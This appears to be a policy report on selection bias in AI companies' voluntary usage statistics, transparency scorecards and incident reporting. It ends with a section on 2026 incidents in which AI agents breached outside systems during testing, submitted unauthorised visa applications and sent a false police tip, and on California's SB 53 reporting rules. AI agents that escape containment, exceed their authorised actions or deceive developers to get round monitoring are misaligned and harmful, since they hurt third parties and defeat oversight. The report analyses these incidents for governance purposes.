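| The same Anthropic study | Claude conversations | Tasks typical of computer and mathematical jobs | 37% |
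| The Decoder, on Anthropic's March 2026 report | Claude.ai and direct business traffic, February 2026 | Coding | 35% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude use | Tasks typical of computer and mathematical jobs | Roughly 30% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Chat and Cowork conversations | Code and technical work as the main output | About 17% |

The last row counts outputs instead of tasks and leaves out Claude Code, where much of the programming happens, so it doesn't show that programming on Claude halved within a few months. OpenAI has no newer figure directly comparable with its 4.2%, because Signals combines programming with data analysis and calculation under "technical help". OpenAI found that almost half of the messages from software and data teams on business accounts were about coding.

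Differences in definition explain part of the gap between ChatGPT's 4.2% and Claude's 33%. The Claude figure covers only conversations that might relate to work, while the ChatGPT figure covers all messages, including those about recipes and homework. In June 2025, about 27% of ChatGPT messages were for work. If every programming message were for work, programming would make up 4.2 / 27, or about 16%, of work messages, which is still only about half of the Claude figure. Chatterji and colleagues think the two products also attract different kinds of users, which seems right given how many of Anthropic's survey respondents work with computers.

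To see how badly one source could mislead a government, imagine a market with only these two products. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. If it also had ten times the use, and 4.2% and 33% were the programming shares of all use, then programming's share of the whole market would be

(10 × 4.2 + 1 × 33) / 11 ≈ 6.8%.

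A government with only Anthropic's data would overestimate programming's share of AI use almost fivefold. It might also assume that most AI programming happens on Claude, although ChatGPT handles more of it in this example (42 units against 33). A government with only OpenAI's data would underestimate programming's share by more than a third.

Larger samples would not reduce the bias, as the formula in the previous section implies. OpenAI's 4.2% is based on 1.1 million messages, so its margin of random error is already about 0.04 percentage points.

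The example also counts a one-line question the same as an hour of automated work. If use were measured by volume of output, a government relying on consumer ChatGPT figures would be much further off, because software work is the largest part of what people do with Codex, and Codex already produces most of the text on business accounts. A cybersecurity agency trying to estimate how much new software AI has written would learn very little from the 4.2% figure.

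This matters for Australia because Anthropic has said it will share Economic Index data with the country. On their own, these data would probably make programmers look more typical of AI users than they are. The size of the distortion may also vary by country. In its September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that coding made up more of Claude's use in countries with low adoption. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, and India 0.27 times as much. Comparing the two countries' figures therefore partly means comparing a broad group of users with a smaller, more technical one. Australian officials can at least check Anthropic's figures against OpenAI's public ones.

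### Companies with nothing comparable

Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to have published comparable breakdowns. Johnston and colleagues reviewed earlier research in June 2026 and discussed studies based on usage data from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, but none based on data from these five. This evidence is only suggestive, because the review was not a search for company reports and a company may have published something since.

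Google and xAI haven't published breakdowns of how people use their chatbots, and a lack of data can't explain why. When Nicholas read the privacy policies of five chatbots in 2024, both companies were monitoring how people used their products, as were OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which later published breakdowns. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba haven't published breakdowns either. They have released model weights, so they can't see everything that people do with their models, but they also run their own chatbots.

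An average of the companies that publish usage reports would be a poor estimate of usage at the companies that don't. Meta offers its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and xAI offers Grok inside the social network X. People who come across a chatbot in a messaging app probably use it differently from people who pay for a programming agent. The omission of Google is a particular problem because its assistant reaches so many people through Android phones and web search. These companies may simply see less benefit in publishing, and there is little reason to treat the lack of reports as a sign of bad conduct.

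### Asking businesses and collecting chats

Governments can bypass developers by asking users. The US Census Bureau's voluntary Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses and publishes results every two weeks. When the Bureau began asking about AI in September 2023, 3.7% of businesses reported using it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By February 2024, the figure was 5.4%.

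Unlike any company's logs, the survey covers customers of every developer, including developers that don't publish usage reports, as well as businesses that don't use AI. But businesses choose whether to reply, and the person filling in the form may not know that colleagues are using ChatGPT. The survey also misses personal use, which made up most of the messages in OpenAI's study.

The Bureau also runs the Annual Business Survey, which companies must answer by law. Kristina McElheran and colleagues used the 2018 edition to study AI use in 2017. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of the AI technologies on the form, but weighting firms by their number of employees raised the figure to just over 18%, because large firms were much more likely to use AI. The legal requirement largely solved the problem of missing firms, but the results were still slow to arrive, and a survey that looks back a year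 or more is of limited use for a technology that changes every few months.

Surveys of businesses also reveal little about what people type. To learn that, researchers can ask users to donate their chats. The best-known collection is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. Another group compiled nearly 100,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a tool people use to post their chats publicly.

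Donated chats have a big advantage over company statistics because outsiders can read them. WildChat found that publicly known prompts for getting round the model's safeguards worked 70% of the time, a figure that a developer would have little reason to volunteer. However, Nicholas notes that people with the interest and technical skill to donate their chats may not represent users in general. A free service attracts people who don't want to pay, and people presumably post conversations on ShareGPT because they find them interesting, so neither is likely to include many questions about, for example, a rash.

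Anthropic encountered this bias when it let outside researchers study Claude. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset where they could compare the automated answers with the conversations. Anthropic (2026) reported that WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and that some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. OpenAI's researchers also checked their classifiers against public conversations. A classifier that performs well on public chats may do worse on private ones, and such mistakes are hard to spot because, under the privacy rules, nobody reads the private chats.

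### Why some companies publish and others don't

Companies that publish usage reports say they want to inform the public. When it introduced Signals, OpenAI (2026) argued that anecdotes dominate the debate about AI and that governments lack consistent figures to guide decisions about training and public investment. Anthropic says it wants to give researchers and policymakers time to prepare for the economic effects of AI.

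The reports are also good advertising. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that every statistic in the Codex paper comes from OpenAI, which has a financial incentive to promote Codex. The paper reports, for instance, that 25.6% of sampled individual users in May 2026 gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours, up from 2.1% in December 2025. A model estimated the hours from the text of the requests, and the figure doesn't show how often Codex completed the work. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* series compares the heaviest business users with typical ones and advises the typical users on how to catch up, which in practice means using more of OpenAI's products.

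Commercial interest probably affects which questions companies answer. The published series contain a great deal of information about adoption, work and productivity, but much less about how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. This does not make the published numbers false. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's own staff are not typical users, and the company names many of its exclusions.

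Nicholas gives three reasons for holding data back. Users may have typed in medical details or their employers' secrets. Competitors could use the conversations to build a rival product cheaply. Researchers at Berkeley, for example, spent about $300 training a model on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations and estimated its quality at roughly 90% of ChatGPT's. Outsiders might also discover that people use a product for harmful purposes, or that it works less well than advertised.

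The first two reasons are strong objections to releasing chat logs but weaker objections to publishing the percentage of messages about health or programming, as OpenAI and Anthropic have shown by publishing such figures. The third reason applies to both statistics and logs, and it is the one that produces selection bias.

### The case for researcher access

Nicholas argues that researchers need to see how people use chatbots so that governments can regulate actual harms instead of imagined ones. Usage data would show how common each risk is and help people weigh trade-offs. For example, in 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections after researchers found that leading chatbots often got such questions wrong. Nobody outside Google could judge whether the restriction did more good by preventing misinformation than harm by blocking useful answers without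 knowing how many people asked Gemini about elections and what they asked.

The third benefit is finding harms that nobody thought to look for. When teenagers posted videos of themselves eating laundry detergent capsules on social media, journalists and health officials could see the videos and respond. If a chatbot privately recommended something equally dangerous, the public might not find out as long as only the company had the logs.

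CDT proposed three routes to better information: chats donated by users, company reports on use in high-risk areas such as health care, and direct access for researchers with technical protections for privacy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's series partly follow the second route. In spring 2026, Anthropic tried a version of the third, giving groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) aggregate results from roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic believes it was the first company to let outsiders publish independent studies of its usage data.

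The researchers chose their own questions, and their contracts let them publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules. It withheld or altered some categories describing how users had got round its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. These changes affected less than 5% of conversations in each study.

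The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves. Outside access is meant to produce results like this, because outsiders framed the question. Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions.

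The pilot was slow and expensive, partly because each dataset needed a privacy review before the researchers could see it. Anthropic selected the three groups and has not decided how far to expand the programme. Nothing requires it to continue, or its competitors to do the same. Donated chats depend less on a company's goodwill, because users can install a browser extension that records their conversations with any chatbot. Companies can block such tools or threaten to sue the people who build them, so Nicholas recommends that lawmakers protect researchers who collect data this way with users' consent.

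## Scorecards and questionnaires that depend on companies answering

Sending companies a questionnaire makes it possible to calculate a response rate, which can't be done for usage reports that companies publish on their own initiative. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 AI companies to describe their practices, and seven did. Five of nine companies answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and three of the same nine have filed a report under a voluntary framework that grew out of the G7. In both indexes, the companies that answered scored at least twice as high on average as those that didn't.

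### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, measures how much companies disclose about their main AI model. It has 100 questions, and a company gets one point for each adequate disclosure. Seven companies filed reports in 2025: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies that did not: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

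The other ten companies have no score. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied, while Adobe, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and others declined. One company said it wasn't an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The third reason is hard to accept, because the three highest scores went to IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which all sell mainly to businesses.

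To score the six companies that hadn't filed, the researchers searched websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. A separate search by an AI agent found extra information on an average of 13 questions per company. A less thorough search would probably have made these companies look worse. All 13 companies could correct their draft scores.

The published scores give these averages for the two groups:

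| Questions | Seven companies that filed | Six that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data (5 questions) | 34% | 13% |
| Impact, such as who uses the model (7) | 43% | 12% |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 65% | 17% |
| The other 81 | 55% | 28% |
| All 100 | 54% | 25% |

IBM and Writer account for the whole gap in usage data scores between companies that filed and those that didn't. The other five filers averaged 12%, about the same as the non-filers. Anthropic did not file but scored 60%, helped by its published studies of how people use Claude. Only Writer (100%) and IBM (80%) scored higher.

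A company can get a perfect score without publishing much usage data. It can earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer both said they lacked details of how their customers use their models. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. A government that wanted figures would probably learn more from Anthropic's disclosures than from Writer's.

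Participation fell sharply in 2025. The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten companies on what they had already published, and they averaged 37. For the May 2024 edition, 14 of the 19 companies contacted filed reports. The average rose to 58, largely because companies disclosed new information in their reports. In 2025 the response rate fell from 74% to 30% and the average score fell to 41.

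Much of the fall in the average comes from a change in who was scored. The 2024 average covers only companies that filed. Among companies that filed in 2025, the average was 54, a drop of 4 points instead of 17. In addition, 55 of the 100 questions were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter.

Some companies did become less open, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used to build its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both stopped filing between the two editions. Anthropic's score fell by only 5 points, presumably because it publishes so much anyway, while Mistral's fell by 37.

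Using public sources to score six of the companies that did not file also narrowed the worst-case bounds. The average for all 23 companies could be anywhere from 16 to 86 with only the seven filers' scores, but from 23 to 66 with all 13 scores. If the ten unscored companies resemble those six, the average is about 34.

### The AI Safety Index and its survey

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on what they do as well as what they disclose. It sent its latest survey to nine companies in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

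A panel of seven experts then graded all nine companies, mainly on public evidence, so companies that ignored the survey didn't automatically fail. But one of the 37 indicators the panel considered was whether the company had answered, so not answering could lower a grade directly, as well as leaving the panel with less evidence.

On a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, the five companies that answered averaged 1.83 and the other four averaged 0.58. Every company that answered outscored every company that didn't, though Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.88 to Alibaba's 0.87.

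In the previous edition, five of eight companies answered (Fortune, 2025). The number of respondents hasn't changed, but xAI has dropped out and Meta has joined. The Future of Life Institute doesn't say why xAI didn't answer. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Two companies are too few to show whether answering the survey raises a company's grade, because other things changed too. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework and run more tests of its models, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

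The survey's roughly 35 questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety plans. Even with complete answers, a government would therefore learn little about how people use the products or how often the products cause harm.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire about how organisations follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers in full. The questions cover practices and policies, including those for reporting incidents, so a company can answer them without saying how many incidents it has had.

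Thirteen companies had committed to take part by the launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu and SoftBank, and the others included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Reports from the first 19 companies appeared that April, according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Eventually, 25 companies reported in the first round, and the total was still 25 in May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* page.

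Any organisation can file a report, so the framework has no response rate of its own, but filing can be checked among the nine companies in the Safety Index. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI filed reports. Meta, Mistral and xAI did not, although all three are based in G7 countries, and neither did the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The three companies that filed averaged 2.32 on the Safety Index, and the other six averaged 0.75. Filing is one of the index's indicators, which probably accounts for a small part of the gap.

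The OECD analysed the first reports in September 2025. In a press release reproduced in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), it said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more secure. That may be true of the organisations that volunteered, but several leading developers were missing. Less than three months later, Wan and colleagues reported that transparency had declined. The two studies addressed different questions, but the difference in who took part probably explains some of the contrast.

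Companies that filed told the Japanese ministry that the process had benefited them internally. The OECD also presents the reports as a way for organisations to show that they are trustworthy, which gives companies with favourable information to report a stronger reason to file.

In June 2026 the OECD released a shorter version of the framework. According to IT-Online, it is meant to make participation easier, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. Easier participation should reduce selection bias, as in the disclosure example earlier, but mostly by bringing in companies that found the full version too much work. It is less likely to affect large companies such as Meta, which have the resources to complete the full version.

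### Do silent companies behave worse?

A low score for a company that didn't answer could mean that it behaves badly or only that it discloses little. The Transparency Index can't show which, because it measures only disclosure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is also hard to tell apart from poor practice in its own index, because companies control what they disclose.

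One of the Safety Index's six categories, "Current harms", depends less on companies' cooperation because it draws partly on standard safety tests that outsiders can run on a company's models and on publicly reported incidents.

| Company | Filed for Transparency Index, 2025 | Answered safety survey, 2026 | Filed Hiroshima report | Overall safety score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | 2.66 | B- |
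| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | No | No | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | No | No | No | 0.33 | F |

Converted to points, the current-harms grades average 1.8 for the companies that answered the survey and 0.6 for those that didn't. This gap of 1.2 is nearly as large as the one in the information-sharing category, about 1.35, where not answering directly affects the grade. Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the others on the safety tests. At least some of the companies that didn't answer therefore seem to have less safe products, as well as disclosing less about them.

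The pattern is too loose to help much in judging a particular company. A regulator that investigated only the four companies that ignored the survey would have included Alibaba, whose test results were better than reviewers expected, and missed Meta. The evidence is also limited because the sample is only nine companies, the reviewers knew which company they were grading, and the category also covers matters such as privacy and military use.

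The Transparency Index's history suggests that saying less also lowers scores considerably. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. If the six companies that didn't file in 2025 had gained that many points by filing, their average would have risen from 25 to about 42, matching the average of the filers other than IBM and Writer. On this rough estimate, filing would account for a little over half of the 29-point gap. The true share could be smaller, because the 2025 questions were harder and companies that refuse to file may be willing to reveal less.

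Better evidence would have to come from sources that cover companies equally, whether or not they answer questionnaires. Researchers could run the same tests on every company's models, or count court cases and complaints per user. A government could also require all the companies to report the same figures. If the companies that don't answer did no worse on these measures, their low scores would reflect only secrecy.

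### What companies have promised to report

The Safety Index also records whether companies have committed to telling governments about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities, and what they publish about misuse. The entries are current as of early June 2026.

| Company | Notice to governments | Public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Procedures for reporting serious incidents within legal deadlines | Regular reports on misuse; counts of banned accounts |
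| OpenAI | No written policy | Regular reports on malicious use since February 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public | A report on misuse of Gemini in January 2025 |
| Meta | Will send authorities summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, "as appropriate" | Would update a model's safety report after a major incident |
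| xAI | No information found | A general aim of transparency, but no commitment to report misuse |
| Mistral | No information found | No information found |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | Chinese law requires them to report unlawful content and misuse | None listed |

OpenAI's entry shows why direct questions are useful. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute had found no information on whether OpenAI would notify governments. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked companies whether they had a written policy of telling outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI answered that it had no such policy. That answer looks bad for OpenAI, but it is more informative than the blanks for xAI and Mistral, since those companies may have no policy or an unpublished one.

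The three Chinese companies may tell their own government much more than they tell foreign researchers. China's rules on generative AI require providers to remove unlawful content and to report both that content and misuse by users to the authorities. These rules are mainly about controlling information and don't directly address catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because regulators expect different things of them.

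Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information with one another about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum said that its members had done so, but it didn't say which companies had contributed or what kinds of incident they had shared.

Anthropic's commitment is the most detailed in the table and the most clearly shaped by law. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. The company has since published procedures, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, for detecting such incidents, assembling a response team and notifying the authorities.

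## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the reporting rules in the United States

In mid-2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was a serious test of companies' promises to report incidents. Because it happened in testing, information about it isn't strictly post-deployment information. But OpenAI had to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail, just as it would after an incident in public use, and American governments had to rely on much the same reporting channels.

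### How the incidents became public

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part a few days later. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

Around the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta disclosed a similar breach a week later (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Reuters then tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

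More cases emerged in the autumn. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two, involving Australia's Medicare statistics portal and Google's Gemini model.

| Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents | Hugging Face announced it, then OpenAI |
| Three companies, by Claude models | Anthropic disclosed it |
| An unnamed company, by a Meta model | Meta disclosed it |
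| A German website, by agents tied to OpenAI | Reuters reported it |
| 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in British government tests | The UK AI Security Institute disclosed them |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | OpenAI emailed the government a month after discovering it |
| Three companies, by Gemini in an outside lab's tests | Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
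| 20 US visa applications, by an Anthropic model | Anthropic told the State Department |
| A false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, by an Anthropic model | Anthropic told the police |

None of these incidents seems to have become public because an American law required a report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, found that the public had learned of recent incidents only from independent research, AI companies, the companies that were breached and government evaluators.

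KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI didn't mean they had had none. By the end of November, both Meta and Google had acknowledged incidents. A government that relied on voluntary disclosure in July would have concluded that only two companies had a problem with runaway agents.

The Australian case shows another weakness of relying on selected companies. Australia's memorandum of April 2026 was with Anthropic, so it did not entitle the government to information about an OpenAI agent. OpenAI sent its notice to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

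Some companies stay silent because they don't yet know what their models have done. Anthropic's model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. The company discovered this in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The Philadelphia tip went to the police in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September. The police learned what had happened in early October and complained of a delay of roughly two months.

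Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, uses the Philadelphia case to show that the delay in reporting an incident can be measured from several starting points. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a reporting deadline counted from discovery would have shortened it by a week or two at most. A developer that monitors its tests badly could meet such a deadline while reporting incidents that are months old.

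### What California's law requires

When the incidents happened, California was the only state with a law in force requiring developers to report this kind of event. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's argument for mandatory reporting resembles the argument about selection bias. On its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. But it says the state needs mandatory, standardised reports because not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk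 management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies a role in checking what they say.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework.

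The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

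A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the reporting form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The list does not include the cause, the number of people affected or the steps the developer has taken.

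The state attorney general enforces the law, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a larger company, the embarrassment of breaking the law is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

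Large developers must also send summaries to the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This duty fits the Hugging Face case better than the incident rule does, because it covers models that the public can't use yet. But it applies only to assessments that a company has made, so what the state learns depends on how thoroughly the company assesses the risk.

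The public cannot obtain incident reports or these summaries through California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. A compulsory report under SB 53 may therefore reach fewer people than a voluntary blog post. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but outsiders can't tell whether companies are reporting at all.

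The main exception to this secrecy is that, from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's official list of due dates, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no report filed so far.

### Why the Hugging Face incident did not count

On 10 August 2026, the California legislature held a hearing on the Hugging Face hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local and KQED attribute this to the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

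That leaves the fourth category, deception of the developer, which requires no physical harm. The law excludes some tests from this category only, and only if they are designed to elicit deception. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which suggests a broader exclusion than the wording provides. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The lawyer would also need to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state's position is reasonable, though not the only possible reading.

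A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair defence of having a threshold, because a small office would struggle to find the reports that mattered if developers had to report every failed login or odd test result.

SB 53 mostly sets its reporting threshold by the harm that results. Two companies could lose control of their agents in the same way, and the law might require a report only from the one whose agents happened to reach a hospital. A regulator that wants to prevent a disaster needs reports from both. The May incident and the breaches that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer did not trigger SB 53 either, and Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the standard.

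The first annual summary may therefore contain very little. An empty summary could mean that no serious incidents happened, that they fell below the reporting threshold, or that companies failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. She also said it was "no secret" that none of the leading companies' models had reached its reporting thresholds when the law passed.

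### What OpenAI let outside investigators examine

The public still learned a good deal about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI published a report and let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, so OpenAI could set the terms of their investigation.

According to METR (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and took no payment from the company. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events in an 18-day window from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. METR says that the inquiry focused mostly on the last seven days of that window.

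The investigators also agreed not to examine several topics. According to METR, these included earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its plans for fixing the problems. Mission Local reports that they also included the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of its security failures.

This is a clear case of selective content. OpenAI cooperated and independent investigators reported their findings, but the terms favoured questions about the models over questions about the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the investigators' work but said that it barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. It was still unclear what the company had known and when. A regulator would need that information to decide whether to penalise OpenAI or require better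 monitoring.

The investigators published the limits of their inquiry, so readers can see which questions remain unanswered. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, which could produce more because the state can go to court for documents. It will probably be slower than the voluntary inquiry, which published its findings in late August, about six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement.

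### Whether to amend SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

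This was a change of position for OpenAI, which in 2024 had fought SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. OpenAI didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, which would have left OpenAI less free to choose what investigators saw. Newsom's office responded to critics of the veto by pointing out that he had signed SB 53, which is designed to allow updates.

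Critics have suggested that tougher rules would protect OpenAI from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, said that smaller developers would find the extra staff and monitoring technology harder to afford. He called the result a regulatory "moat". OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, when it wrote to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

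Disclosure theory partly supports the critics. OpenAI had already begun paying for better monitoring and said this had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law that made its competitors pay for monitoring too would help OpenAI, much as a ban on CFCs would have helped S.C. Johnson.

But the charge is weaker against SB 53 than it would be against a general AI law. Training a model with 10^26 operations probably costs tens of millions of dollars in computing alone, so very few start-ups are frontier developers. The law's heavier duties also apply only above $500 million in revenue. The competitors that would bear the costs of complying are mostly companies like xAI and Meta. Kimura's argument would be stronger if the state later extended the rules to smaller companies. He also accepts that the rules might be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

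OpenAI's definition matters more than its motives, because a company that helps write a reporting threshold has some influence over which of its future incidents will count. The definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack but probably not the visa applications or the false tip, since neither seems to have involved breaking through security to reach confidential information.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. The definition was still narrow at the end of November. On the first day of the new session, in December, lawmakers introduced several AI bills, including some on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

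### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the beginning of 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, which lawmakers had modelled on the other two, in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

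New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report, a fifth of the time California allows. But Fischer and Presta say both states define an incident in essentially the same way as California, so the Hugging Face hack would probably have fallen outside their rules too.

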